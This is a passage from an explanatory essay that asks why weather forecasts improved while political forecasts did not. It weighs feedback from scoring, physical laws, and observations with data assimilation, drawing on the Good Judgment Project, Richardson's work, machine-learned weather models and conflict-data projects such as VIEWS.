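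A third of them had no training. Another third were trained to imagine different futures and give them consistent probabilities. The rest had training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Each course took about 45 minutes. Within each group, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25.

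In the second season, from June 2012 to April 2013, the researchers compared forecasters who had probability training with those who had none, and forecasters who worked alone with those who worked in teams of up to 15. They also put the 60 best forecasters from the first season into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

The volunteers saw their Brier scores on a leaderboard and earned $150 to $250 a season regardless of accuracy. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average. Eighty-five closed in the first season and 114 in the second. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

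The table gives average scores from the second season on the original Brier scale, for questions open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Teams of superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

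Teamwork helped more than training, and each improved both calibration and discrimination. Superforecasters scored far better than everyone else. They did about as well in their first week on a question as people working alone did in the final week.

The statistical tests are less conclusive than they look because they use the number of forecasters as the sample size. The hundreds of people in each group answered the same 114 questions, and a different set of questions might have favoured another group. The best reason to trust the results is that training and teamwork also helped in the first season, when the questions were different.

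The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret because the researchers did not assign people to those teams at random. It could come from talent, working with other good forecasters, or effort. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Luck can't be the main explanation, because a group chosen for its luck would have fallen back towards the average the next season, and this one did not. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

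### Did the feedback cause the improvement?

The project is weaker evidence for the feedback view than it seems, because every participant received feedback. The researchers varied training and teamwork but never withheld scores from one group for comparison.

They could still check whether forecasters improved as their scores accumulated. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people, excluding superforecasters, on the 344 questions that had resolved by the end of the third season. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. The table shows how this gap varied.

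| Forecasters | Average confidence | How often they were right | Overconfidence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly made people less confident, and teamwork mostly made them right more often. Moore and colleagues suspect that feedback mattered, as it does for weather forecasters, but they acknowledge that forecasters should then have improved with experience. Forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and those with three seasons of experience were no better calibrated than those with one.

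They were also much less overconfident than the experts in Tetlock's earlier study, whose confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average. Much of the difference may have arisen because the tournament's questions covered the next few months and its recruits had no reputation as experts to defend, rather than because they were scored. Even without regular scores, Tetlock's experts were only about 3 points overconfident on short-term questions outside their own fields.

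A rival explanation for the lack of improvement is that calibration is quick to learn. Suppose that events a forecaster calls 80% likely happen only 60% of the time. If the events were independent, about 36 such forecasts would normally reveal the error. A short course that warns people about overconfidence may correct much of this error before they make any forecasts. After that, forecasters can improve only by getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which takes much longer to learn from scores.

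### How many questions it takes to learn

A single question can make the worse forecasting method look better. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, in line with how often such deaths had happened, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question on the original Brier scale, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

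With more questions, luck averages out. Suppose that two forecasting methods answer the same questions and that one is better by 0.02 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale. The gap between them varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Researchers usually want a test that detects a real difference 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. For that they need

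((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)² = 21² ≈ 440 independent questions.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the detection rate. Because the formula squares the ratio, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. In the first week of a question, untrained teams beat untrained individuals by 0.08 on the original scale, or 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. Detecting a difference of that size would take only about 110 questions, roughly the number in one season of the tournament.

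At the tournament's pace of roughly 115 questions a year, 440 questions would take nearly four years, as long as the whole tournament lasted. In practice it would take longer, because political questions are seldom independent.

Weather services collect outcomes much faster. Bickel and colleagues used 734 American weather stations over two years, which gives up to 535,820 forecasts per provider at each lead time. If each station counted separately, the stations would produce the required 440 outcomes in a single day. But neighbouring stations often get the same weather. In 77.7% of the periods in St. Louis, either all twenty gauges recorded rain or none did. Winkler and Murphy's figures imply that the twenty gauges gave no more information about how often it rained than one and a half independent gauges.

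A cautious estimate might count the 734 stations as only ten independent places and use only one day in three, because weather persists from day to day. Forecasters would still get about 1,200 independent outcomes a year at each lead time, so collecting 440 of them would take a little over four months instead of nearly four years.

This advantage belongs to weather services more than to individual forecasters. On the same assumption about days, a forecaster in one town gets about 120 independent outcomes a year, roughly as many as the tournament offered. But the town forecaster answers the same question every day and learns the result almost at once. In the tournament, a lesson about Italian politics might not help much with the next question, about North Korea.

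### Better forecasters or better models

The main objection to the feedback view is that it explains how people become calibrated, while most of the progress in weather forecasting came from better computer models. American rain forecasters were already well calibrated in the 1970s, before most of the improvement in forecast range, which has grown by about one day per decade. That improvement is measured by anomaly correlation, which is calculated from the computer's own maps, so forecasters' judgement doesn't affect it.

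Kahneman and Klein argue that feedback helps people only up to a point. People with enough quick feedback will find any simple and reliable cue, but they often miss weak cues and use them inconsistently. Where only weak cues remain, a formula can do better than an experienced person. They cite a review of 136 comparisons between human judgement and mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63, the humans did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

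Defenders of the feedback view can reply that the people who build the models need feedback too. Before a weather centre adopts a new version of its model, its staff run the old and new versions for the same dates and compare the scores. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, advises that checking forecasts should also reveal the nature of their errors. For example, Bickel and Kim found that The Weather Channel's long-range forecasts were poor, partly because a computer system avoided probabilities of 50%.

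Developers of weather models can also get feedback without waiting for new weather. They can run a new version on the past twenty years of weather and score thousands of forecasts. Researchers can test a statistical model of politics on past events in a similar way, but they can't test human forecasters like this, because anyone who remembers 2011, for example, already knows that Berlusconi left office that year.

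The Good Judgment Project used scores to choose between methods on a small scale. After the first season, the researchers dropped the training in imagining different futures, which had helped less than the training in probability, and grouped the best forecasters together. They also developed a formula for combining forecasts that gave some forecasters more weight than others, counted older forecasts less and pushed the average away from 50%.

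These changes were large enough to show up within a season or two. But with the same variation between questions, an improvement of 0.01 would take about 1,760 questions to detect, or fifteen years at the tournament's pace. Weather centres can measure small improvements, so they can accumulate them as long as their developers keep finding more to test.

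## The view that physical laws made the difference

Supporters of a second view credit the laws of physics for the steady improvement in weather forecasts. Because the atmosphere obeys known equations, weather modelers could calculate tomorrow's weather from today's, trace errors to their causes and correct them. Nobody has such equations for wars or elections, so on this view political forecasters would have little basis for improving even with perfect feedback.

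### Calculating the weather from equations

In 1904 the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by observing the present state of the atmosphere and then using the laws of physics to calculate how it would change. Lynch explains in *The Origins of Computer Weather Prediction and Climate Modeling* that Bjerknes described the air at each point by seven quantities: pressure, temperature, density, humidity, and the wind in three directions. Solving for these seven unknowns required seven equations, which physicists had found by the end of the nineteenth century.

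| Law | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Newton's laws of motion for air on a rotating planet (three equations, one per direction) | How pressure differences, gravity, friction and the Earth's rotation change the wind |
| Conservation of mass | How density changes when more air flows into a place than out of it |
| Conservation of energy | How temperature changes when air expands, contracts or gains heat |
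| Gas law | The pressure of air with a given density and temperature |
| Conservation of water | How humidity changes as the wind carries moisture and as water evaporates or condenses |

Nobody can solve these equations exactly for the whole atmosphere, so computers approximate the answer. Modellers divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and give each box one value for each quantity. The computer uses those values to work out how fast each quantity is changing, calculates new values for a short time step later, and repeats the process. Bauer and colleagues report that ECMWF's main model in 2015 had grid points 16 km apart and a ten-minute time step, so a ten-day forecast took 1,440 steps.

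Suppose a west wind blows at 10 metres per second, and the air at the next grid point, 16 km to the west, is 1 °C colder. In ten minutes the wind moves the air 6 km, or 6/16 of that distance, so the temperature drops by about 0.4 °C. The new temperature changes the pressure, which changes the wind, which then carries heat differently in the next step. Forecasters who drew weather maps by hand could project a steady wind forward, but Lynch notes that they could not work out these interactions by intuition.

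A thunderstorm may be only a few kilometres wide and fit inside one box, so the model can't calculate it directly. Modellers add formulas that estimate, from the average conditions in the box, how much heat and moisture such storms move and how much rain they drop. Similar formulas cover radiation, turbulence near the ground and the drag of small mountains. These formulas are approximations rather than physical laws, but they supply the heating, cooling and friction that the large-scale equations need, and Bauer and colleagues consider them crucial to a model's skill.

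Ensembles add an estimate of uncertainty. ECMWF runs its model 50 times, slightly varying the starting state and the formulas for clouds and other small processes. If it rains in 20 of the 50 runs, the chance of rain is about 40%. The runs drift apart sooner in some weather situations than in others, so forecasters can see when to trust the forecast.

The laws have not changed since Bjerknes's time, so they cannot by themselves explain why forecasts got better after 1981. Bauer and colleagues attribute the progress mainly to better formulas for small-scale processes, to ensembles and to better estimates of the atmosphere's starting state. Supporters of the physical view can answer that these improvements all depended on the laws. A better measurement of the wind over the Pacific improves a forecast for Europe only if the forecaster can calculate what that wind will do next.

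### Richardson's weather forecast

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, used the same kind of mathematics to try to calculate both the weather and the causes of war.

Richardson learned of Bjerknes's plan in 1913, when he joined the British Meteorological Office. Its forecasters searched an index of old weather maps for one that resembled the current map, and expected the weather to develop as it had before. Richardson doubted this method. He pointed out that astronomers predict the positions of the planets very accurately without assuming that the whole sky will ever repeat an earlier arrangement.

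To demonstrate the alternative, he calculated by hand how pressure and wind would change over six hours at two points in central Europe. At one point, his calculation gave a rise in surface pressure of 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of normal air pressure, but the measured pressure there had hardly changed. He published the result anyway in a 1922 book.

Richardson calculated only one time step, which rules out the popular explanation, discussed in American Scientist, that his step was too long and errors multiplied from one step to the next. He blamed his initial wind data, which was closer to the truth. In the real atmosphere, winds and pressure differences nearly balance each other, so the weather changes slowly. Errors in the measured winds upset that balance, and the equations then produced large, fast waves that the real atmosphere did not contain. Richardson took the rate of change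 at one moment and assumed it would last six hours, like someone predicting the tide from the rise of a single wave.

Lynch later repeated the calculation with a computer model, using Richardson's data and grid, and got virtually the same 145 hectopascals. When he filtered the fast waves out of the starting data and ran the model again, the change fell below 1 hectopascal, which is realistic and showed that the equations had been right.

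The American meteorologist Jule Charney had already found another way around the problem, by simplifying the equations so that the fast waves could not arise. In 1950 his group ran four one-day forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Each took about 24 hours to compute, as long as the period it covered, but the forecasts resembled the large-scale flow that followed. Richardson lived to read the results and called them "an enormous scientific advance" on his own attempt.

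### Richardson's arms-race equations

During the First World War Richardson served in a Quaker ambulance unit and began to write equations for the causes of war. In his model, *x* and *y* are the arms of two rival countries:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries add to their arms. The constants *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of its own arms restrains it, and *g* and *h* measure its grievances. Arms can grow without limit if the reactions outweigh the restraints, so that *kl* is greater than *ab*, and they settle at a fixed level if the restraints are stronger.

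Richardson tested the model on the military budgets of two alliances, France with Russia and Germany with Austria-Hungary. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, reproduces the calculation. He assumed that both alliances had the same reactions and restraints, which let him add the two equations. Combined spending should then rise each year in proportion to its excess over some threshold. The best fit gives a threshold of about £195 million and a yearly rise of 0.73 times the excess.

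The four countries spent £199.2 million in 1909 and £204.8 million in 1910, an average of £202 million. The equation gives a rise of 0.73 × (202 − 195) = £5.1 million, and the actual rise was £5.6 million. The table shows all four intervals, in millions of pounds.

| Years | Average combined spending | Rise by the equation | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| 1910–11 | 209.9 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
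| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| 1912–13 | 263.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

Richardson interpreted the threshold as the amount of military spending that goodwill between the alliances, including their trade, could offset. Spending in 1909 was only slightly above it. In a passage that Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reprints, he wrote that foreign politics at the time had "a rather machine-like quality", less predictable than the moon but more predictable than an unmarried young man.

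The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Richardson chose two numbers, the threshold and the rate, to match only four points. The equation also gives absurd results when extended to later years. Spending above the threshold slightly more than doubles every year, so by 1920 the four countries would have been spending about £13 billion. War broke out before then, but the equation could not have predicted when, because it does not include the decision to fight.

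Meteorologists could repair the weather forecast because they could check its parts separately. Physicists had established the equations long before anyone forecast with them, and Lynch could change the starting data without changing the rest of the method. Smith (2020) explains in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that researchers could not tell which part of the arms race model was at fault. Arms could mean military spending, warships or even hostility. The restraint term *a* could reflect exhaustion, slow bureaucracy or the speed at which a country moves towards the level of arms it wants. If the data contradicted the model, the theory might be wrong or the researchers might have measured the wrong thing. If the data agreed with the model, it might still be wrong about the cause, since spending also grows steadily when each country's own arms industry pushes it up.

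Richardson could choose even the form of his equations, whereas a meteorologist can't choose different laws of motion after a bad forecast. Richardson also tried a version in which each country reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. He rejected it because arms always level off in that version, and arms races do happen.

The relations may not last either. Smith reports that researchers found some of the better evidence of two countries' military spending responding to each other's in a stable way in India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997. That relation seems to have broken down afterward, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Lynch, by contrast, could rerun a forecast for a day in 1910 because air still behaved as it had then.

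Richardson's statistics on how often wars happen and how many people they kill have lasted much better, and other researchers have widely replicated them. But a pattern in the sizes of past wars can't show whether two particular countries will fight next year.

### Drift in models of political instability

Most later forecasters of political violence have relied on statistical patterns instead of equations of motion. Jack Goldstone and colleagues published one of the best-known models in 2010. It predicted outbreaks of political instability, including civil wars and collapses of democracy, from a few facts about each country, such as its type of government, its infant mortality and whether its neighbours were at war. They reported that, two years ahead, the model could distinguish countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with more than 80% accuracy. Partial democracies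 split into hostile factions were at the greatest risk.

Goldstone and colleagues checked the model on data from 1995 to 2004 that they had not used to build it. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that its accuracy peaked in those years and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies rather than partial democracies, did not fully explain the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict had similar problems.

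Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of political instability change over time. Because of this drift, relations a model learned from old data can stop holding for new cases. Testing a model on data it hasn't seen guards against patterns that existed only by chance in the old data, but it can't show that real patterns will last beyond the test period.

Some of the decline may instead be due to chance. Researchers are more likely to publish a model that tested well, and some models test well partly by luck, so they tend to do worse later even if nothing has changed. The same could be true of the other two models. Either way, 80% accuracy in one decade did not guarantee 80% in the next.

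### Forecasts from game theory

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, comes closer to calculating political outcomes from general principles. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has used it for forecasting since the 1980s. Experts list everyone who can influence a decision and estimate what each of them wants, how powerful they are and how much they care. A computer program then calculates who will press whom to give way, on the assumption that all of them pursue their own interests, and repeats the calculation until their positions settle.

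Supporters often quote a success rate of about 90%, which goes back to the CIA's use of the model in the 1980s. *Factions and Policon* (1987), by Stanley Feder of the CIA, reports that ordinary intelligence analysis was also usually right, but that the model hit the exact outcome twice as often. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence for game theory. The greater precision is better evidence, though the agency was judging its own forecasts.

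Other tests have been less favourable. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Thomson and colleagues compared several models of how governments bargain over European laws. An average of what the participants wanted, weighted by their power and interest, did at least as well as most of the more elaborate models. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green described six conflicts to different groups and asked what the parties would decide. Game theorists were right 37% of the time, people using their own judgement 28%, and people who acted out the roles 64%. The game theorists were not using Bueno de Mesquita's program, so the result is stronger evidence against game theory as an aid to judgement than against his record.

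Better mathematics also can't improve a game-theoretic model's starting data, which are experts' opinions. Forecasters have no instrument to measure how much a minister cares about an issue.

### Copying meteorology in election forecasts

In 2014 the political scientists Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier argued that election forecasters should learn from meteorology. Forecasters had been modeling American presidential elections since the late 1970s, mostly using the president's popularity and the state of the economy. Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier recommended a firm basis in theory, more state polls, regular updates during the campaign, averages of several models, and adjustments by experts who know what a model leaves out.

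They opened with Richardson's failed forecast, which they wrongly blamed on his neglect of the Earth's rotation. His equations included rotation, and Lynch traced the failure to the starting data. But their main point, that a bad first forecast can lead to progress, holds for Richardson and partly for elections. In 2000 most models predicted an easy victory for Al Gore. Forecasters decided that they had overlooked the disadvantage a party faces when it seeks a third term without its popular president on the ballot, and many models now allow for incumbency.

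This correction was much harder to test than Richardson's. There were only seventeen presidential elections from 1948 to 2012, so a model can include only a few factors, as Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier acknowledge. With so few cases, forecasters who add a factor after each miss can soon explain every past election without predicting the next one any better.

Model averaging was easier for election forecasters to copy. In 2012 an average of 13 forecasts gave Barack Obama 50.6% of the two-party vote, and a more sophisticated combination gave 50.3%. Obama won about 52%. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it can't remove an error that most of the models share. Weather ensembles have the same limitation, but centres can detect a shared error within weeks and correct it. Election forecasters can borrow most of a weather centre's methods, but their theory is that voters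 tend to reward a good economy, and they must estimate how strong that tendency is from the same few elections.

### Weather models without equations

Machine-learned weather models are a direct test of the physical view, because their developers do not program the laws of motion into them. A typical model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. In training, a computer compares such predictions with decades of past weather and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own predictions as input.

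The method partly resembles the index of old weather maps that Richardson rejected. But the model can learn how the air at any place responds to its surroundings, so it doesn't need a past day whose whole map matched the current one. One global map from ERA5 has about a million grid points to learn from.

When ECMWF's AIFS went into regular service in February 2025, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over leading physics-based models, with energy use per forecast about a thousand times lower. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that a version that also forecasts ocean waves had about 10% less error in wave height than ECMWF's physical wave model, a gain of roughly one day of lead time. Physics-based forecasts of the upper air took about a decade to gain a day.

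The strongest results come from Google's WeatherNext 3, which now runs operationally. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the best medium-range probability forecasts yet. The system issues a new forecast every hour instead of every six, and its error for temperature near the ground is substantially lower than that of competing global models. It also produces an ensemble of 64 forecasts up to 15 days ahead by adding random noise inside the model. In 2015, Bauer and colleagues wrote that statistical methods could not adequately estimate a forecast's uncertainty and that forecasters needed many complete physical simulations.

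Learned models are now catching up at longer lead times too. Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, reports that an experimental ECMWF model matches the physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth, with much smaller systematic errors. It also forecasts the rain clouds in the Madden–Julian oscillation, a disturbance that travels eastward around the tropics, skilfully for about eight days longer than the ensemble does.

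Physics-based models still lead in some regions. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) cites scores for wind near the ground on which ECMWF's learned ensemble was better than its physics-based one in the tropics and the northern hemisphere but worse in the southern hemisphere outside the tropics. ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026, so that comparison may already be out of date. For the start of the Indian monsoon, *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) found that no single model, learned or physical, was best in every region and on every measure.

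### What learned models take from physics

Nobody wrote the physical laws into these models, but physics-based models produced most of the data they learned from. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan note in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that the vast majority of machine-learned systems depend on ERA5 for training and on ECMWF's physics-based estimate of the current atmosphere for their starting states. Instruments did not measure the wind at every height over every stretch of ocean in 1985, but ERA5 has values for all of it because a physical model calculated them from the measurements that did exist. A system trained on ERA5 therefore learns from weather that already roughly obeys the equations. It also learns the physical model's mistakes, including those in rain and surface temperature, which Rasp and colleagues say are well known.

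Several groups have tested learned systems without some of this help. In *HealDA* (2026), a learned system estimated the starting state directly from observations, and a learned model then made the forecast. The forecasts were about as good as if they had started from an 18-hour-old forecast instead of a fresh estimate, a loss equal to about seven years of progress at the historical pace. Errors then grew at the usual rate, so the whole loss came from the starting state. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) cites tests in which starting states from the best learned systems were about as inaccurate as an ordinary 36-hour forecast.

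Rasp and colleagues trained part of WeatherNext 3 on readings from weather stations, ships and buoys, and its temperature predictions had strong biases in places with few instruments, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They greatly reduced the biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations for each hour of data, with values taken from the physics-based data.

Systems that use no physics-based data do well for a few hours ahead. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the United States and Europe that beat the established physical models on most measures of weather near the ground for up to 18 hours. Its advantage shrank with lead time, and after 14 hours its temperature forecasts fell slightly behind those of the American short-range model. It was weakest along the Canadian border, where weather arrived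 from outside the area it covered. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) describes a learned model that forecast satellite images of clouds. Adding ERA5 data improved it at every lead time, but a physical model still overtook it after about six hours.

Zhao and colleagues say that global systems trained only on observations still lag well behind the physical models, but ECMWF is testing one in real time. The system uses the latest 30 hours of measurements and can produce a forecast within minutes of new ones arriving, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026). If such a system matched the best week-ahead forecasts, defenders of the physical view could no longer say that learned models get their skill from equations.

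Defenders of this view could still say that the models depend on the atmosphere obeying laws, whether or not anyone writes those laws down. A relation between pressure and wind that held in 1959 holds in 2026, so old weather remains useful for training. Drift does affect learned weather models, but much of it comes from changes in the forecasting systems that supply their data. When ECMWF prepared its 2026 upgrade, which would change the starting states that WeatherNext 3 receives, Google added trial data from the new version to the training set. Goldstone's model could not be corrected this way if the causes of instability were changing.

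Critics of the physical view say the learned models show that political forecasters might not need equations if they had stable patterns and a long, complete record. Defenders can reply that the equations made the weather record complete, since a physical model can calculate the wind between two weather stations. Nobody can similarly calculate what a cabinet decided in private from what the newspapers printed.

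The historical record also supports this view, since all the gains in range from 1981 to 2013, before learned models were in use, came from physics-based models. Those physics-based models will continue to influence the training data. ECMWF has begun producing ERA6, a new reanalysis covering more than 75 years, and expects the first data in late 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

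## The view that observations and computing made the difference

Richardson's equations were sound in 1922, but the wind measurements he used were not good enough. Supporters of this view think the decisive change since then was the supply of measurements, along with computers fast enough to use them. Researchers who forecast wars work mostly from news reports of past violence, and no instrument measures what a government intends. If this view is right, political forecasts should improve as political data improve.

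### Data assimilation

Instruments never cover the whole atmosphere, so a forecast can't start from observations alone. Weather services fill the gaps by repeatedly running a forecast a few hours ahead, correcting it with the observations from those hours, and starting the next forecast from the corrected state. The size of each correction depends on how much they trust the forecast and the observation.

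Suppose the short forecast gives 10 °C at some place and a thermometer there reads 12 °C. Forecasts of this kind are typically wrong by 1 °C, and the thermometer by 0.5 °C. The service gives the reading a weight of

forecast error² ÷ (forecast error² + reading error²) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8,

so it moves the estimate 80% of the way towards the reading, to 11.6 °C. If the two errors are unrelated, the new estimate is typically wrong by only 0.45 °C, which is better than either the forecast or the thermometer. With a poor thermometer, typically wrong by 2 °C, the weight would be 0.2 and the estimate 10.4 °C.

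The service also uses the reading to correct the forecast for places without a thermometer. If forecast errors in a nearby town are usually as large as those at the station, and the two have a correlation of 0.5, the service raises its estimate for the town by half as much, or 0.8 °C.

Satellite data need an extra step because satellites measure radiation rather than temperature or humidity. The service calculates how much radiation the satellite should receive if the short forecast is right, then uses the difference between this and the measured amount to correct the forecast. In 2015, ECMWF made about 10 million such calculations for each 12-hour batch of data, covering more than 60 instruments, according to Bauer and colleagues.

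### Growth in observations and computing

By then, weather centres were using around ten million observations a day. These made up only 5–10% of the volume of satellite data but held most of the information useful to the forecast. The more serious problem was a lack of particular measurements, above all of winds high over the tropics, which cover about half the Earth.

Computing power for forecasting grew about tenfold every five years from the 1980s, or about a millionfold over thirty years, while forecasts gained about three days of range. That is about half a day for each tenfold increase, and some of that gain had other causes.

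Much of the extra computing went into finer grids. ECMWF's single forecast had a grid spacing of 16 km in 2015 and 9 km by 2020, when its ensemble ran at 18 km, according to ECMWF's *Forecast performance in 2020*. Going from 16 km to 9 km takes about 3.2 times as many grid points. The time step usually has to shrink in proportion, which brings the total to about 5.6 times as much computation.

Bauer and colleagues did not expect this growth to continue in the same way, because faster computers were using too much electricity. They estimated that the next generation of global models would need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation and about ten times as much power. Machine-learned models use far less energy per forecast and have since made electricity use a less pressing limit.

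### Separating the causes

Bauer and colleagues say it is difficult to divide the credit between better models, better assimilation and more observations, because each helps the others. In the thermometer example, a better model improves the starting state even with the same thermometer. If the model cuts the typical error of the short forecast from 1 °C to 0.6 °C, the error of the corrected estimate falls from 0.45 °C to 0.38 °C.

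In *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, Källén and Magnusson (2013) set out to estimate how much each of the same three causes contributed to thirty years of gains at ECMWF, using a simple model of how forecast errors grow. As an invented example of how such a model can help, suppose that errors grow by half each day and that flaws in the forecast model add another 0.5 units a day.

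| | Error after one day | Error after five days |
|---|---|---|
| Starting error of 1 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| Starting error halved | 1.25 | 10.4 |
| Model's flaws halved | 1.75 | 10.9 |

After one day, halving the starting error has helped much more than the other improvement, but after five days the two have helped almost equally. Researchers can therefore work out which kind of improvement took place by comparing errors at several lead times. The method works best in the first several days because real errors eventually level off.

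Better assimilation or more observations can reduce the starting error, and the growth of errors doesn't show which did. Researchers can separate the two by using one fixed system to forecast past weather again, as ECMWF does with ERA5. If those forecasts are better for recent years than for the 1980s, the gain must come from the observations or from weather that was easier to predict. Any further improvement in the real forecasts must come from the model and the assimilation.

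The split still depends on which system the researchers freeze, because observations improve forecasts more in a system that can use them. Satellites were already observing the southern oceans in the 1980s, well before four-dimensional assimilation made better use of the data. An estimate made with a modern frozen system would therefore include a benefit from those early satellites that forecasters at the time did not get.

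Weather centres also run trials that leave out one type of observation. *Effects of ocean observations on medium-range weather forecasting*, a poster on ECMWF's combined ocean and atmosphere model, describes several. In separate runs, the researchers left out sea-surface temperatures, drifting floats, moored buoys, all instruments in the water, or satellite measurements of sea level, and in one run they used no ocean observations at all. They concluded that the ocean's starting state matters for forecasts of both the atmosphere and the sea.

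Such trials can make each type of observation look less valuable than it is, because the others partly replace it. If the earlier example had two thermometers, each typically wrong by 0.5 °C, the estimate would typically be wrong by 0.33 °C. Removing one thermometer would raise that error only to 0.45 °C, so each would seem to matter little, but removing both would raise it to 1 °C.

A third kind of experiment corrects the forecast in one region while it runs. In February 2014, a six-day forecast for Europe was badly wrong because it misplaced a large wave in the jet stream. Bauer and colleagues describe how researchers traced the error back to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When the researchers reran the forecast and kept that region close to its observed state, the error over Europe fell by about half. This was an unusually bad forecast, so missing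 observations probably cause a smaller share of the error on an ordinary day.

Some recent gains came from making better use of old kinds of observation. In November 2024 ECMWF began to assimilate temperatures measured two metres above the ground, which weather stations had recorded for generations. ECMWF's *Forecast upgrade improves wind and temperature predictions* reports substantially better forecasts of wind and temperature near the ground, especially in the northern winter. But the same upgrade changed how ECMWF estimates the uncertainty of the starting state and of the model, so the improvement can't all be credited to the new data.

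Forecast scores alone would not settle any of this. ECMWF once investigated a period in which its main forecast seemed to stop improving, although each new version had done better than the last in tests. It considered whether the atmosphere had become harder to predict and whether the choice of skill measure had hidden the gains.

Together, these experiments support a weaker form of the observations view. Better knowledge of the starting state clearly improves forecasts. Adding data helped much less on its own, because weather services needed a good model and a good assimilation method to turn the data into a starting state.

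### What political forecasters can measure

Most forecasters of war depend on lists of violent events. One of the main lists, from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), records where and when each event happened and how many people died. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, uses these records to forecast deaths month by month, up to three years ahead, for whole countries and for squares about 55 km across.

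Conflict data arrive late by the standards of meteorology. UCDP issues provisional counts before final ones. When research teams forecast the months from July 2024 for a VIEWS competition, their latest data were from April. ACLED, another project that records conflict events, also needs time. When the forecasting website Good Judgment Open asked how many deaths ACLED would record in Sudan in the first half of 2025, it planned to check the figure no earlier than 17 July, more than two weeks after the period ended.

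A bigger problem is violence that nobody records. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) explains that most event data come from news reports. The recorded locations and death counts are accurate enough for forecasting at this scale. But reporters may ignore an event that doesn't seem newsworthy, or never hear of it because news can't get out. It is therefore hard to tell how much violence is missing, and the missing share differs between conflicts.

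Data assimilation works because weather services know roughly how wrong each instrument is. In the thermometer example, calculating the weight of 0.8 required knowing the thermometer's error, 0.5 °C. Political researchers have only begun to estimate the errors in counts of war deaths. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to the project's funder, lists the first cross-country assessment of how uncertain these counts are, which combined expert judgements with simulations.

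Data on the causes of war are worse than data on the violence itself. Many countries publish economic and social figures only once a year, or only for the whole country, and some governments misreport them. Economic and social conditions also change too slowly to show in which month fighting will start. Mittermaier and colleagues say that models therefore rely heavily on past violence, and are better at identifying places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out. The VIEWS team also wanted to forecast backlash against women's rights, but according to PRIO it found no dataset to train a model on.

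The usable record is also small. Mittermaier and colleagues had data on 13,110 squares in Africa and the Middle East for 334 months up to October 2017, or about 4.4 million entries. Deaths occurred in fewer than 0.4% of them, which leaves at most 17,500 examples of violence from nearly 28 years. A weather centre takes in more than 500 times as many observations in one day. More computing power would not fix this shortage of examples. The researchers suspect that the rarity of conflict explains why large neural networks, which need a lot of data, have not yet done better than simpler methods at this task.

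### The first VIEWS competition

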